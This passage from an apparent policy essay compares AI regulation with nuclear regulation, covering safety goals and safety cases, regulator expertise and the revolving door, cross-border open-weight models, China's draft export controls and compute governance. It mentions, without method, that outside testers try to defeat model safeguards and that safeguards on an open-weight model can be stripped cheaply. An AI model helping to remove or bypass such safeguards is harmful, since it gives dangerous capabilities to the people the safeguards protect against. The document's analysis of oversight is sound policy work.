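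A natural hazard caused a worse surprise in Japan. The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant assumed in the 1960s that a tsunami there would reach about 3 metres. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, raised the estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company asked for more study instead of building defences, and Japan's regulator did not make it act. The tsunami of March 2011 reached roughly 14 metres and flooded nearly all the diesel generators. Multiplying the failure rates of individual generators underestimates the chance of losing them all when a single wave can disable them together.

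Fukushima also exposed a gap in the American safety goals, which measure only deaths. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, but the radiation caused no early deaths, so the accident would barely count against an objective based on prompt fatalities. NRC staff had pointed out in 1997 that there was no goal for contaminated land. After Fukushima, the commissioners decided to update their cost-benefit guidance instead of the goals. The NRC's safety goal policy has not changed since 1986, so even the nuclear industry's agreed measure of harm omits mass evacuation and contaminated land, which most people would count as a disaster.

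New reactor designs have been a third difficulty. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing rule that would suit any reactor technology, because the existing rules assumed water-cooled plants. Core damage frequency is an awkward measure for some newer designs, such as those whose fuel is already liquid. The new rule, Part 53, became final in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) puts the work at more than five years. At its recent pace, Anthropic would make about twelve releases in that time.

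Much of the argument over Part 53 was about whether it should include numbers. In published edits to a draft, the NRC deleted a paragraph containing the numerical health objectives, in line with the commissioners' 1990 decision. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants now propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, and show how the design meets them. Applicants can still use the older, more detailed rules.

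The NRC is meanwhile revising most of its other rules. An executive order set the deadline, and the White House is reviewing the results. An NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) said that some of the rules were decades old and no longer made sense. That may well be right, but politicians can also use a fast rewriting process to weaken standards.

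Nuclear power has only partly met the condition that the science be settled enough for a standard to last for years. AI differs mostly in speed. Nuclear regulators faced serious surprises decades apart and had time to revise their rules in between, while an AI regulator may have only months.

### Goals, safety cases and expiry dates

One remedy is for the law to set goals and leave out the detailed rules. The NRC's experience suggests first stating the goals in words. In 1983 the commissioners decided that people near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk", and that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. They tried out numerical targets for these goals for two years, during which nobody could use the numbers in licensing or argue about them in hearings. An AI law could similarly require that a model not give a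 beginner substantially more help with a biological weapon than existing sources do. Two years would be too long for an AI trial, but a shorter one would let a regulator find out whether a number is meaningful before a company's release depends on it.

A goal still needs evidence, and this is the purpose of a safety case, a structured argument by the operator that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases heavily. For a frontier model, a safety case on biological weapons might run as follows:

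1. The main claim is that releasing the model will not substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon.
2. The developer supports this with two separate arguments, that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, and that its safeguards would block most requests for the rest.
3. Evidence for the first comes from tests on a version without safeguards. Evidence for the second comes from outside experts who try to defeat them.
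4. The developer lists its assumptions, for example that nobody steals the weights.
5. It also states what would disprove the case, such as a method of bypassing the safeguards that spreads online.

A safety case keeps the burden of proof on the developer and can include new kinds of evidence without a new rule. A regulator can reject it by identifying a step in the argument that doesn't hold. The weakness of a safety case is that its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the danger. A regulator should therefore pay somebody to write the opposing case.

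Where a regulator does use fixed tests, each should have an expiry date. A test might lapse after a year, or earlier if several models score above 90% on it. The lapse has to be automatic, because companies that pass an easy test have an incentive to lobby to keep it. The law also has to set out what happens after a test lapses. If the old test stays in force until a new one is ready, companies benefit from delay. Ending approvals based on the old test after a short grace period would make companies want a replacement as much as the regulator does.

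The last remedy is to repeat the assessment after release. Nguyen and colleagues note that a one-time certificate fails for a system that keeps changing. Williams and Scurrell propose that outside evaluators run automated simulations, have expert testers attack the model, and monitor it in use. This would catch some harms that build up over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. Continuous supervision of the developer would supply some of the evidence for these assessments. Repeated assessment works only if the regulator can make the developer change or withdraw a model when the results get worse, so it would not work for open-weight models.

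### Whether discretion makes capture easier

These remedies replace a fixed limit with somebody's judgement, which is easier to influence. One commenter on Part 53 told the NRC that the rule gave a reference dose of 25 rem for an accident but no acceptable frequency, and that this omission exposed applicants to potentially arbitrary decisions. The agency replied that applicants define the criteria for most events themselves and that the rule as a whole was sufficient. The commenter feared that a regulator would be too strict, but the same gap would also let a friendly regulator be too lenient, since an official who accepts a weak target has broken no rule. Dave and colleagues describe how one undefined term, "credible events", led to long disputes in the NuScale review, with NRC staff interpreting it differently.

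The counterargument is that a fixed test can serve the industry just as well. A company that passes an outdated test can demand approval, and a regulator with no discretion has to grant it, whatever its staff think of the model. Companies also know more than officials about designing tests, so they may shape the test in their favour from the start. Chilk's memorandum supports leaving some room for judgement, because in it the commissioners told staff not to hold back from proposing new requirements merely because they could not quantify the benefits.

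Both answers seem right, but for different periods. A fixed rule protects the regulator better while a test is new and hard to pass, but it mainly protects the companies once models have outgrown the test. Since AI tests become outdated quickly, a regulator without discretion would often have to approve models on evidence its own staff did not believe. Discretion is the smaller risk, as long as outsiders can see how the regulator uses it. The regulator should publish its reasons for each approval and refusal, along with as much of the safety case as security allows. A standing committee of outside experts should give its opinion in public before each decision.

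The NRC has such a committee but is narrowing its role. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports a rule that concentrates the Advisory Committee's reviews on new or safety-significant issues, to meet the licensing deadlines. This might be reasonable for the tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but an AI regulator would have hardly any familiar cases, so its committee should review every frontier model.

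Technical standards carry over to AI with these changes. A regulator can base a refusal on written goals and a published safety case, which others can examine. This is a weaker basis than the 2,200-degree limit, because two competent reviewers could read the same safety case and disagree. The regulator would then have to rely on the quality of its own reviewers.

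## Expertise: what the regulator knows and what the companies know

A regulator that cannot check a company's claims depends on that company, whatever powers the law gives it. Suppose a developer files a safety case, with 200 pages of test results, arguing that its new model cannot help a beginner make a nerve agent. The regulator has the power to refuse the licence and inspect every log. But if nobody on its staff can tell whether the tests were hard enough, it can only believe the developer or ask the people who wrote the safety case to explain it.

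The regulator's staff do not have to know everything the company's engineers know. Checking a claim takes fewer people than building a model, and because the company bears the burden of proof, the regulator can refuse approval when the evidence is weak. But its staff must be able to recognise weak evidence and notice which tests the company left out.

### How the NRC came to know about reactors

American officials knew about reactors before electricity companies did. The Atomic Energy Commission's national laboratories designed many early reactors, and the US Navy had a nuclear submarine at sea almost three years before the first full-scale civilian plant produced power. When Congress created the NRC in 1974, the agency took over the old commission's regulatory staff and got its own research office.

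The research office paid for experiments that no company had much reason to run. In tests that ended in 1985, engineers deliberately let the cooling water escape from a small reactor in Idaho. Researchers compared the results with the predictions of accident codes, computer programs that simulate what happens inside a failing reactor. Sandia National Laboratories developed one such code, MELCOR, for the NRC. It models an accident from the loss of cooling to the release of radioactive material. An NRC reviewer who doubts an applicant's figures can therefore repeat the calculation with a tool the applicant did not supply.

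NRC's *Task V.F Organization and Management* describes a reorganisation after the Three Mile Island accident that applied research results more directly to regulations and rules. The agency also draws on the knowledge of outside bodies such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

The Navy has trained thousands of people to run reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers, and some of them later joined the NRC without having worked for a licensee. Other NRC staff came from the national laboratories. The agency also hires from the industry but has never had to rely on it. Many of its engineers have stayed for decades, although it has lost staff since 2025. An engineer who found a weakness in a pump design twenty years ago may remember it when another applicant proposes something similar.

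AI has no equivalent of the Navy. Private companies trained the frontier models, so nearly everyone with first-hand experience of training them has worked for a developer.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

In 2011 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Japanese civil servants usually change posts every two or three years, and NISA's officials often moved to and from other parts of METI. An official who had just learned how a plant's emergency cooling worked might soon be handling trade policy, or promoting the reactors he had supervised. The power company engineers these officials dealt with had often spent their whole careers at the company.

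The Japanese parliament's own inquiry into the Fukushima accident interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise had "resulted in 'regulatory capture'" and delayed new rules. It called the regulators' independence from politicians, ministries and power companies a mockery.

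The inquiry's evidence shows that in 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote safety guidelines, left preparations for severe accidents to the power companies because of their "technical competency" and "expertise". Some of the equipment the companies chose was weaker than the equipment for normal operation. NISA told the companies that they did not have to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get the documents.

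NISA also adopted the industry's method for estimating tsunamis as a standard without examining whether it was valid. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had developed the method with what the inquiry called improper involvement by the power companies. NISA did not gain much from knowledge from abroad either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States ordered its plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. The inquiry thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant, had adopted them.

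NISA also failed to act on dangers it knew about. It had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and it knew that the plant needed strengthening against earthquakes. Yet it let TEPCO move its own deadline for the full earthquake review from June 2009 to January 2016. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* separates three causes of regulatory failure: a lack of resources, mismanagement and poor technical expertise, and capture. In Japan the second seems to have contributed to the third. Officials who relied on the companies for technical arguments were badly placed to dispute them, and officials who saw a danger worked for a ministry that wanted the reactors to keep running. Better engineers would have removed only the reliance on the companies.

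### The rule against going back

In June 2012, parliament passed a law to replace both regulatory bodies, and the new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened that September under the environment ministry. One stated purpose of the Act is to remove the harm done by "vertically-divided administration", meaning ministries that each look after their own interests (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012).

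The inquiry wanted a "no-return rule", "without exception", under which officials who joined the new regulator could never go back to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would apply to only seven senior officials out of 485 staff. The Act also allowed exceptions for the first five years. The reason for this caution was probably practical, since most of the civil servants who understood reactors came from NISA, and some might have refused a job they could never leave for their old ministry.

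The evidence on whether the reform worked is mixed. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, call the changes cosmetic and say the NRA has not shown enough independence or transparency. Kurokawa chaired the inquiry, so he knows the subject well but is also judging the government's response to his own recommendations. The paper cites a January 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader said inspectors lacked the freedom to go where they wanted and respond immediately. News coverage of the review said the NRA also needed more competent staff. Japan has since changed its inspection law to give inspectors freer access.

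The NRA publishes its dealings with companies more fully than NISA did. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident* describes rules for interviews with regulated companies and a commitment to full disclosure. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal of its kind, and NISA probably would not have made the same decision.

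But the old contacts have not disappeared. In December 2022 the NRA acknowledged that its staff had discussed longer reactor lifetimes with METI officials before the commissioners had asked for any work on the subject. In early 2026 the antinuclear group CNIC complained that the NRA takes staff on loan from companies it regulates and puts them in its licensing department. The rule on returning to ministries does not cover staff who return to companies. Nobody can say how much difference the rule made, because Japan changed the regulator's ministry, powers and staff rules at the same time.

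### Staff, pay and computers at the AI testing bodies

The American testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, including benefits and office space, with nothing left for computing. The UK AI Security Institute, with about eight times as much money, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they also did research and promoted the use of AI, and only one of its units dealt mainly with the safety of the most capable models. The office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people.

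Ordinary US federal salaries stop at $197,200 in 2026. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, so its top salary is roughly the same. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives typical salaries of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst and $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer. A government can pay both of those, but not the $1 million that Thomas, in the proposal for a FINRA for AI, gives as the price of a good AI engineer. That is about five times the federal ceiling, and the very best engineers cost far more. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

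Universities could in principle supply people with no ties to the developers, as the Navy did for the NRC. But *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Even METR, a non-profit, gets computing credits from the laboratories it works with.

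The British institute is better equipped than most public testers because it has priority access to government supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips, while the developer xAI had about 200,000 at a single site in 2025. Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so this gap matters more when a tester wants to find out why training produced a dangerous behavior, which usually requires training other models and comparing them.

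People already move in both directions between the companies and the public testers. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the British institute and became its chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become its chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, joined Anthropic in 2025 soon after leaving the government. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had worked at Anthropic and then at the British institute. These moves show that the field has few employers and that public testers have depended on the companies for some of their best people. They don't suggest that anyone behaved improperly.

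### A 2024 estimate of how many people AI testing needs

Stein and colleagues asked when a government should test a product itself and when it can leave the work to private auditors. They compared nine systems of oversight, eight American and one European:

- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors;
- the safety of aircraft, medical software and radio devices;
- company accounts and credit ratings;
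- large online platforms in the EU.

They graded each industry as low, medium or high on several variables, using rough public measures. The table gives the main variables for nuclear cybersecurity and for advanced AI as it was in 2024.

| Variable | How the study measured it | Nuclear cybersecurity | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the risk | Length of technical standards, and how many were still in draft | Medium | High or medium |
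| Harm to outsiders | Britain's official register of national risks | High | Anywhere from low to high |
| Cost of verification | How intrusive the tests have to be | Medium | Medium or high |
| Sensitivity of information | Strictest secrecy rules that apply | High | Low or high, depending on the test |
| Market concentration | Sum of the squared market shares | High (1,500) | High (1,875) |

The last AI figure is for an assumed market of six firms, two with 25% each and four with 12.5% each. The calculation is 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875.

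Public bodies did more of the work where these values were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, government staff collect the evidence together with the plant's employees and judge it themselves. For radio devices, private laboratories do most of the testing and the government mainly checks the laboratories. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the AI tests that involve dangerous abilities, secret information or a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could review a company's governance and most of its security, and run simple benchmark tests.

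The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. Another possible reason a government tests nuclear plants itself is that it has done so since the 1950s. The recommendation is still sensible, because a private firm that hopes for repeat business is a poor judge of evidence that nobody else can see.

Its staffing estimates are much weaker, and the study calls them rough. It counted about 36 NRC staff for nuclear cybersecurity, rounded this to 40, and scaled that up by revenue to a $25 billion American AI industry, which gave 1,250 to 2,000 people. But only 12 of the 36 worked on cybersecurity, while the others dealt with mock attacks on plants and workers' fitness for duty. Counting only the 12 would cut the estimate to roughly 400 to 700. The same method gave 600 to 900 people with aircraft safety as the model, and 100 to 200 with medical devices.

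Revenue is also a poor guide because it grows much faster than the number of models to test. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than $25 billion a year. If the industry reached $100 billion, the nuclear comparison would imply 5,000 to 8,000 testers, about two to three times the NRC's entire staff.

A better estimate is based on the amount of work that testing requires. The study expected each of four demanding kinds of model test to need 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks proved serious, or 40 to 400 person-months per model. Five to ten developers each releasing a model every five months would produce 12 to 24 models a year, and testing them all would take between 40 and 800 full-time staff. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but the American centre's staffing would be at the very bottom of it even if the centre spent nothing on computers.

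Since 2024, the EU has gained the power to demand access to models, and private evaluators have taken on a larger role. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent private auditors should examine whole companies, partly so that society does not have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill. They define four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Current practice reaches only the lowest, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits, so the preference for private auditors is not surprising, but the paper is more credible because they are frank about how little today's audits can establish.

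Government would still need its own expertise if it relied on private auditors. It has to decide whether an auditor is competent, and an agency that can't judge a model itself will find that hard.

### A sceptic's objection

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that regulators cannot gather the scattered, changing information they would need to steer a technology, and that agencies without expertise turn to the industry for guidance, which lets large companies shape the rules. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as compensation for harm and the punishment of fraud, which courts can adapt case by case.

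This argument is strong against an agency that tries to predict where AI is going, but weaker against one that checks a particular claim about an existing model. Courts also need expert witnesses to judge such claims, and those witnesses often come from the same companies. Courts also usually hear the case after the harm has happened.

### Better pay and borrowed staff

Higher pay is the obvious remedy, and an AI regulator would need to set its own, as American bank regulators do. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the NRC keep skilled staff by using federal "special rates", which raise salaries for jobs that are hard to fill but stop at the same ceiling as ordinary pay. Those rates may be enough for nuclear engineers, but they would not be enough for an AI regulator's staff. The regulator would not have to match the companies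 fully, since some people accept less money to do public work or to see every developer's models. The British institute has hired senior researchers on that basis.

Borrowing staff is quicker, and a federal programme already lets universities, non-profit organisations and national laboratories lend people to agencies. The laboratories are especially useful because they have experts on nuclear and biological weapons and large computers of their own. Staff on loan from a developer would know the most, but they would expect to return to a company whose application they had just reviewed, which is what CNIC objects to in Japan.

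### Guaranteed access and the regulator's own tools

Regular access to models also builds expertise. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in several industries learned by seeing company information year after year. For the same reason, they advise AI institutes to run tests themselves. A tester who has examined ten models is more likely to notice an odd result in the eleventh. If a company withdraws access, staff also lose the chance to keep learning from its models.

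The regulator also needs its own tools. The British institute has published Inspect, free software for testing AI models and a modest counterpart to the NRC's accident codes. Testers can use it to repeat a developer's test without relying on the developer's software, but it cannot predict a model's behavior as MELCOR predicts an accident.

AI tools could help a small staff do more by searching logs, rerunning experiments and looking for gaps in a safety case. But the best tools come from the companies under review. A regulator could use one developer's model to check another's work, compare several answers, and run open-weight models on its own computers for the most sensitive files. It would still need people who can tell when the tools are wrong, so the tools justify hiring fewer junior reviewers, but not fewer experts.

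### Why the revolving door is harder to close

The people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for a frontier developer, and many will want to do so again. Strict limits on moving between the regulator and the companies keep these people out, but loose limits let in staff with conflicts of interest, such as shares in the companies, friends who work there and hopes of a better-paid job.

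Nuclear regulators have the same conflict in a milder form. A resident inspector who moves every seven years may work closely with two or three reactor companies in a career. A ban on joining those companies would still leave at least 17 other operators, as well as reactor designers and national laboratories. An AI supervisor who takes part in industry-wide comparisons will have supervised all five to ten frontier developers, so the same ban would rule out all of them.

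A researcher who leaves a $1 million job for a $200,000 one loses $1.6 million in pay over two years. A two-year ban afterwards doubles that loss if the researcher can find only similarly paid work during the ban. At Anthropic's recent pace, about five generations of models would also come out in that time, leaving the researcher's knowledge badly out of date. Few people would accept these terms, and those who did might not be the ones the regulator most needed.

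Restrictions on people joining the regulator also cause problems. Federal officials generally have to stay out of cases that affect their own investments and, for a year, most cases that involve a recent employer. If a regulator's best testers came from OpenAI, people who knew less about OpenAI's systems would have to review its models. With only six developers to oversee, excluding an official from one developer's cases removes about a sixth of the work that person could do.

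Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction. A regulator should have them too, with the length depending on the person's power over decisions. American law already bars senior bank examiners from taking a paid job with a bank they examined for a year after they leave the agency. A similar ban could cover officials who approve models or lead inspection teams, and the regulator should pay them during it. If 20 people left each year and each received $400,000, this would cost $8 million, less than 3% of a $300 million budget. Junior testers could leave without a ban, but would have to report job offers at once and stop working on cases involving the company that made the offer. Recruits should sell their shares in developers before they start.

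Under this arrangement, a junior tester can still go easy on a company in the hope of a job offer, and no rule can prevent that entirely. Having two people from different backgrounds check each important finding would make it harder.

An AI regulator can copy the NRC's in-house expertise if Congress lets it set its own pay, guarantees it access to models and computers, and pays for the cooling-off periods. The NRC could draw on the Navy and national laboratories, which already knew the technology, but an AI regulator would have to buy most of its knowledge from the industry it oversees and then train its own people. Japan's rotation of officials is a separate danger, and an AI regulator inside a department that promotes AI could repeat it even with generous salaries.

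## National jurisdiction: AI models cross borders

A reactor stays in one country, though fallout from an accident can spread to others. After Chernobyl, rain brought radioactive caesium down on hill farms in Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and the government restricted sheep sales from some of them until 2012. British officials had no authority over the Soviet plant, but they could shut down every reactor in Britain.

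This control supports a regulator's independence from industry. A company that dislikes a strict regulator can build its next plant abroad, but it cannot move an existing one, so threatening to leave gives it little leverage. But the regulator's power depends on its government holding the territory. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government complains that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevents the Ukrainian authorities from exercising effective control there.

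An AI model is a file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it to another country in about 21 minutes.

### Foreign peer review

A national regulator has no higher authority abroad to notice if it grows too close to its industry or government. Foreign peer review partly makes up for this. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each country must report every three years on how it meets the treaty's articles, according to the British regulator, ONR (2026). Other countries read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The treaty has 98 parties, and 87 attended the meeting in April, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

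The verdicts are usually polite. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI (2026), reports that the meeting recognised four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts. But even general statements can be useful. VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports that the parties agreed by consensus that stable funding is essential to a regulator's independence, which a regulator facing a budget cut can quote to its finance ministry.

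The IAEA also sends review missions to countries that ask for them. A team of foreign regulators and IAEA staff spends about two weeks comparing the country's rules and practice with the agency's standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to India* (2015) covers a mission to Mumbai led by a Canadian, with a British deputy. At the time, India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board answered to a commission whose chairman also ran the department in charge of the country's nuclear programme. The mission recommended that the government put the board's independence into law and separate the board from bodies with other responsibilities.

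The government told the Parliament of India that the mission had acknowledged the board's "functional independence", and then mentioned the recommendation. The IAEA announced that a follow-up mission in 2022 found the board had acted on all the 2015 findings. But only parliament could pass a law about the board, and the IAEA could not make it do so. The missions' findings are not binding because, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes Indian regulatory review* notes, responsibility for safety stays with each country. They help most where someone in the country already wants the change. Japan, for example, gave its inspectors freer access after a critical IAEA review in 2016.

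Peer review could work for AI almost unchanged because it examines the regulator, not the technology. Foreign reviewers could ask who funds an AI regulator, who can dismiss its head and whether it has ever refused a release, all without seeing a model's weights. The main obstacle is that few countries have an AI regulator to review, and rivalry between countries is another. Hatz describes Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. So American and Chinese officials could probably compare their rules long before their tests.

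### Remote access and copies the developer holds

A regulator's power to stop an AI model from being used depends on where the weights are and who controls them. Most people use AI remotely. The weights stay on the developer's servers, perhaps on another continent, and users reach the model through a website, an app or an API, which connects other companies' software to it.

A regulator can order the developer to stop serving local users, and can press app stores and internet providers to help. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone could still reach the service through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Such blocking keeps a model away from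 most ordinary customers, but it doesn't prevent the developer from training models or someone abroad from using one to attack a hospital in Italy.

Sometimes the developer keeps a copy of the weights in a data centre inside the country, often to give faster service or to keep customers' data there. This is the closest AI comes to a reactor, because the regulator can enter the building, demand the logs and order the company to switch off the servers. The developer can then serve the same customers from abroad, so the regulator still needs the power to block remote access. A law requiring local copies would give the regulator something to seize, but it would also give thieves another copy to target.

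### Open weights and the House chairmen's report

Users of an open-weight model download the weights and run them on their own computers instead of the developer's. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that run Chinese models this way.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one, so a regulator would have no foreign supplier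 to question, fine or exclude.

A national regulator might not find the model either. The chairmen of the two committees point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

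The chairmen compare the trend with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Radios on masts are easier to find than copies of a model's weights. Criminals can also use the same weights as companies such as Airbnb. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

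The most serious example for a safety regulator is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer reported that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. Someone with a few thousand dollars of computing can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. On this timeline, withholding Mythos Preview delayed public access to that level of ability by about five months.

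Regulators can still impose rules on companies they can identify. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product. This would have revealed the Moonshot model in Cursor if the supplier had filled it in honestly. None of these measures would stop criminals from using the models or remove copies already on people's computers.

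The report mixes safety with commercial rivalry, and its evidence of dependence is uneven. DoorDash said that replacing one model could take six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Washington has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a combination of procurement bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors. The support would come from a bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An American regulator could examine an American model before its developer published the weights, but afterwards it would have no more control over the copies than it has over Qwen.

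### The EU's power over market access

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so the Commission can fine a provider or restrict its model even if the provider has no office or data centre in Europe. Foreign providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU.

These powers work as long as the company wants European customers. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, and losing the market would usually cost it more. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A developer that gives its model weights away and has neither sales nor property in Europe could ignore both the fine and exclusion from the market.

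The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission also has the legal power to order a provider to "recall" a model, but recalls are better suited to products like faulty cars. A car's owner wants the fault repaired, while someone who has downloaded a model may prefer the dangerous version.

### China's draft export controls

An importing country would have an easier task if the country where a model was made controlled its export. China proposed to do this on 16 October 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a draft list of 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, 23 of which concern AI. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed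 technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, lists the thresholds. A model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Unlike a compute threshold, the ranking test doesn't go out of date, but it gives some power to whoever compiles the ranking.

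The draft treats a restricted model more or less strictly depending on how the model leaves the country. The ministry's explanation appears in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website, online software or a light version on a device | Outside the controls |
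| Local deployment abroad | Controlled |
| Local deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| New open-source release | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |

The draft is therefore strictest about copies that a known company supplies to a known customer, and lenient about open weights, which nobody can control after release. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the restrictions don't cover their open versions, so Airbnb could keep using Qwen.

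This makes more sense if the aim is to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. The ministry does give safety reasons, and the draft prohibits exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. But the ministry also wants to encourage open-source development, and China gains influence when foreign companies build on its models. Foreign safety regulators can't expect much help from a list designed around those interests.

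Moving abroad does not always free a company from its home government. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was over. Even after the move, China had enough power over the people and technology involved to stop the sale. Governments can use this kind of power for industrial policy as easily as for safety.

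### Chips and data centres

Computing power is the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Sastry and co-authors, whose work Hatz includes in her review, give four reasons why governments can control it:

- **Detectability:** training a frontier model takes a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- **Excludability:** a supplier can refuse to sell chips, or a cloud company can cut off a customer.
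- **Quantifiability:** officials can count chips and estimate how much computing they can do.
- **A concentrated supply chain:** a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

Uranium passes through a few conspicuous facilities before anyone can use it in a bomb, so officials can monitor it without knowing what every scientist is thinking. A national regulator needs a fixed site to oversee, and controlling chips would partly provide one for AI.

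It would do so mainly for training, which takes so many chips that officials can hardly miss them. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. Running a finished model can take far fewer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 would hold the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 24 would leave room to run it. Officials have little chance of finding 24 chips, which would fit in three servers.

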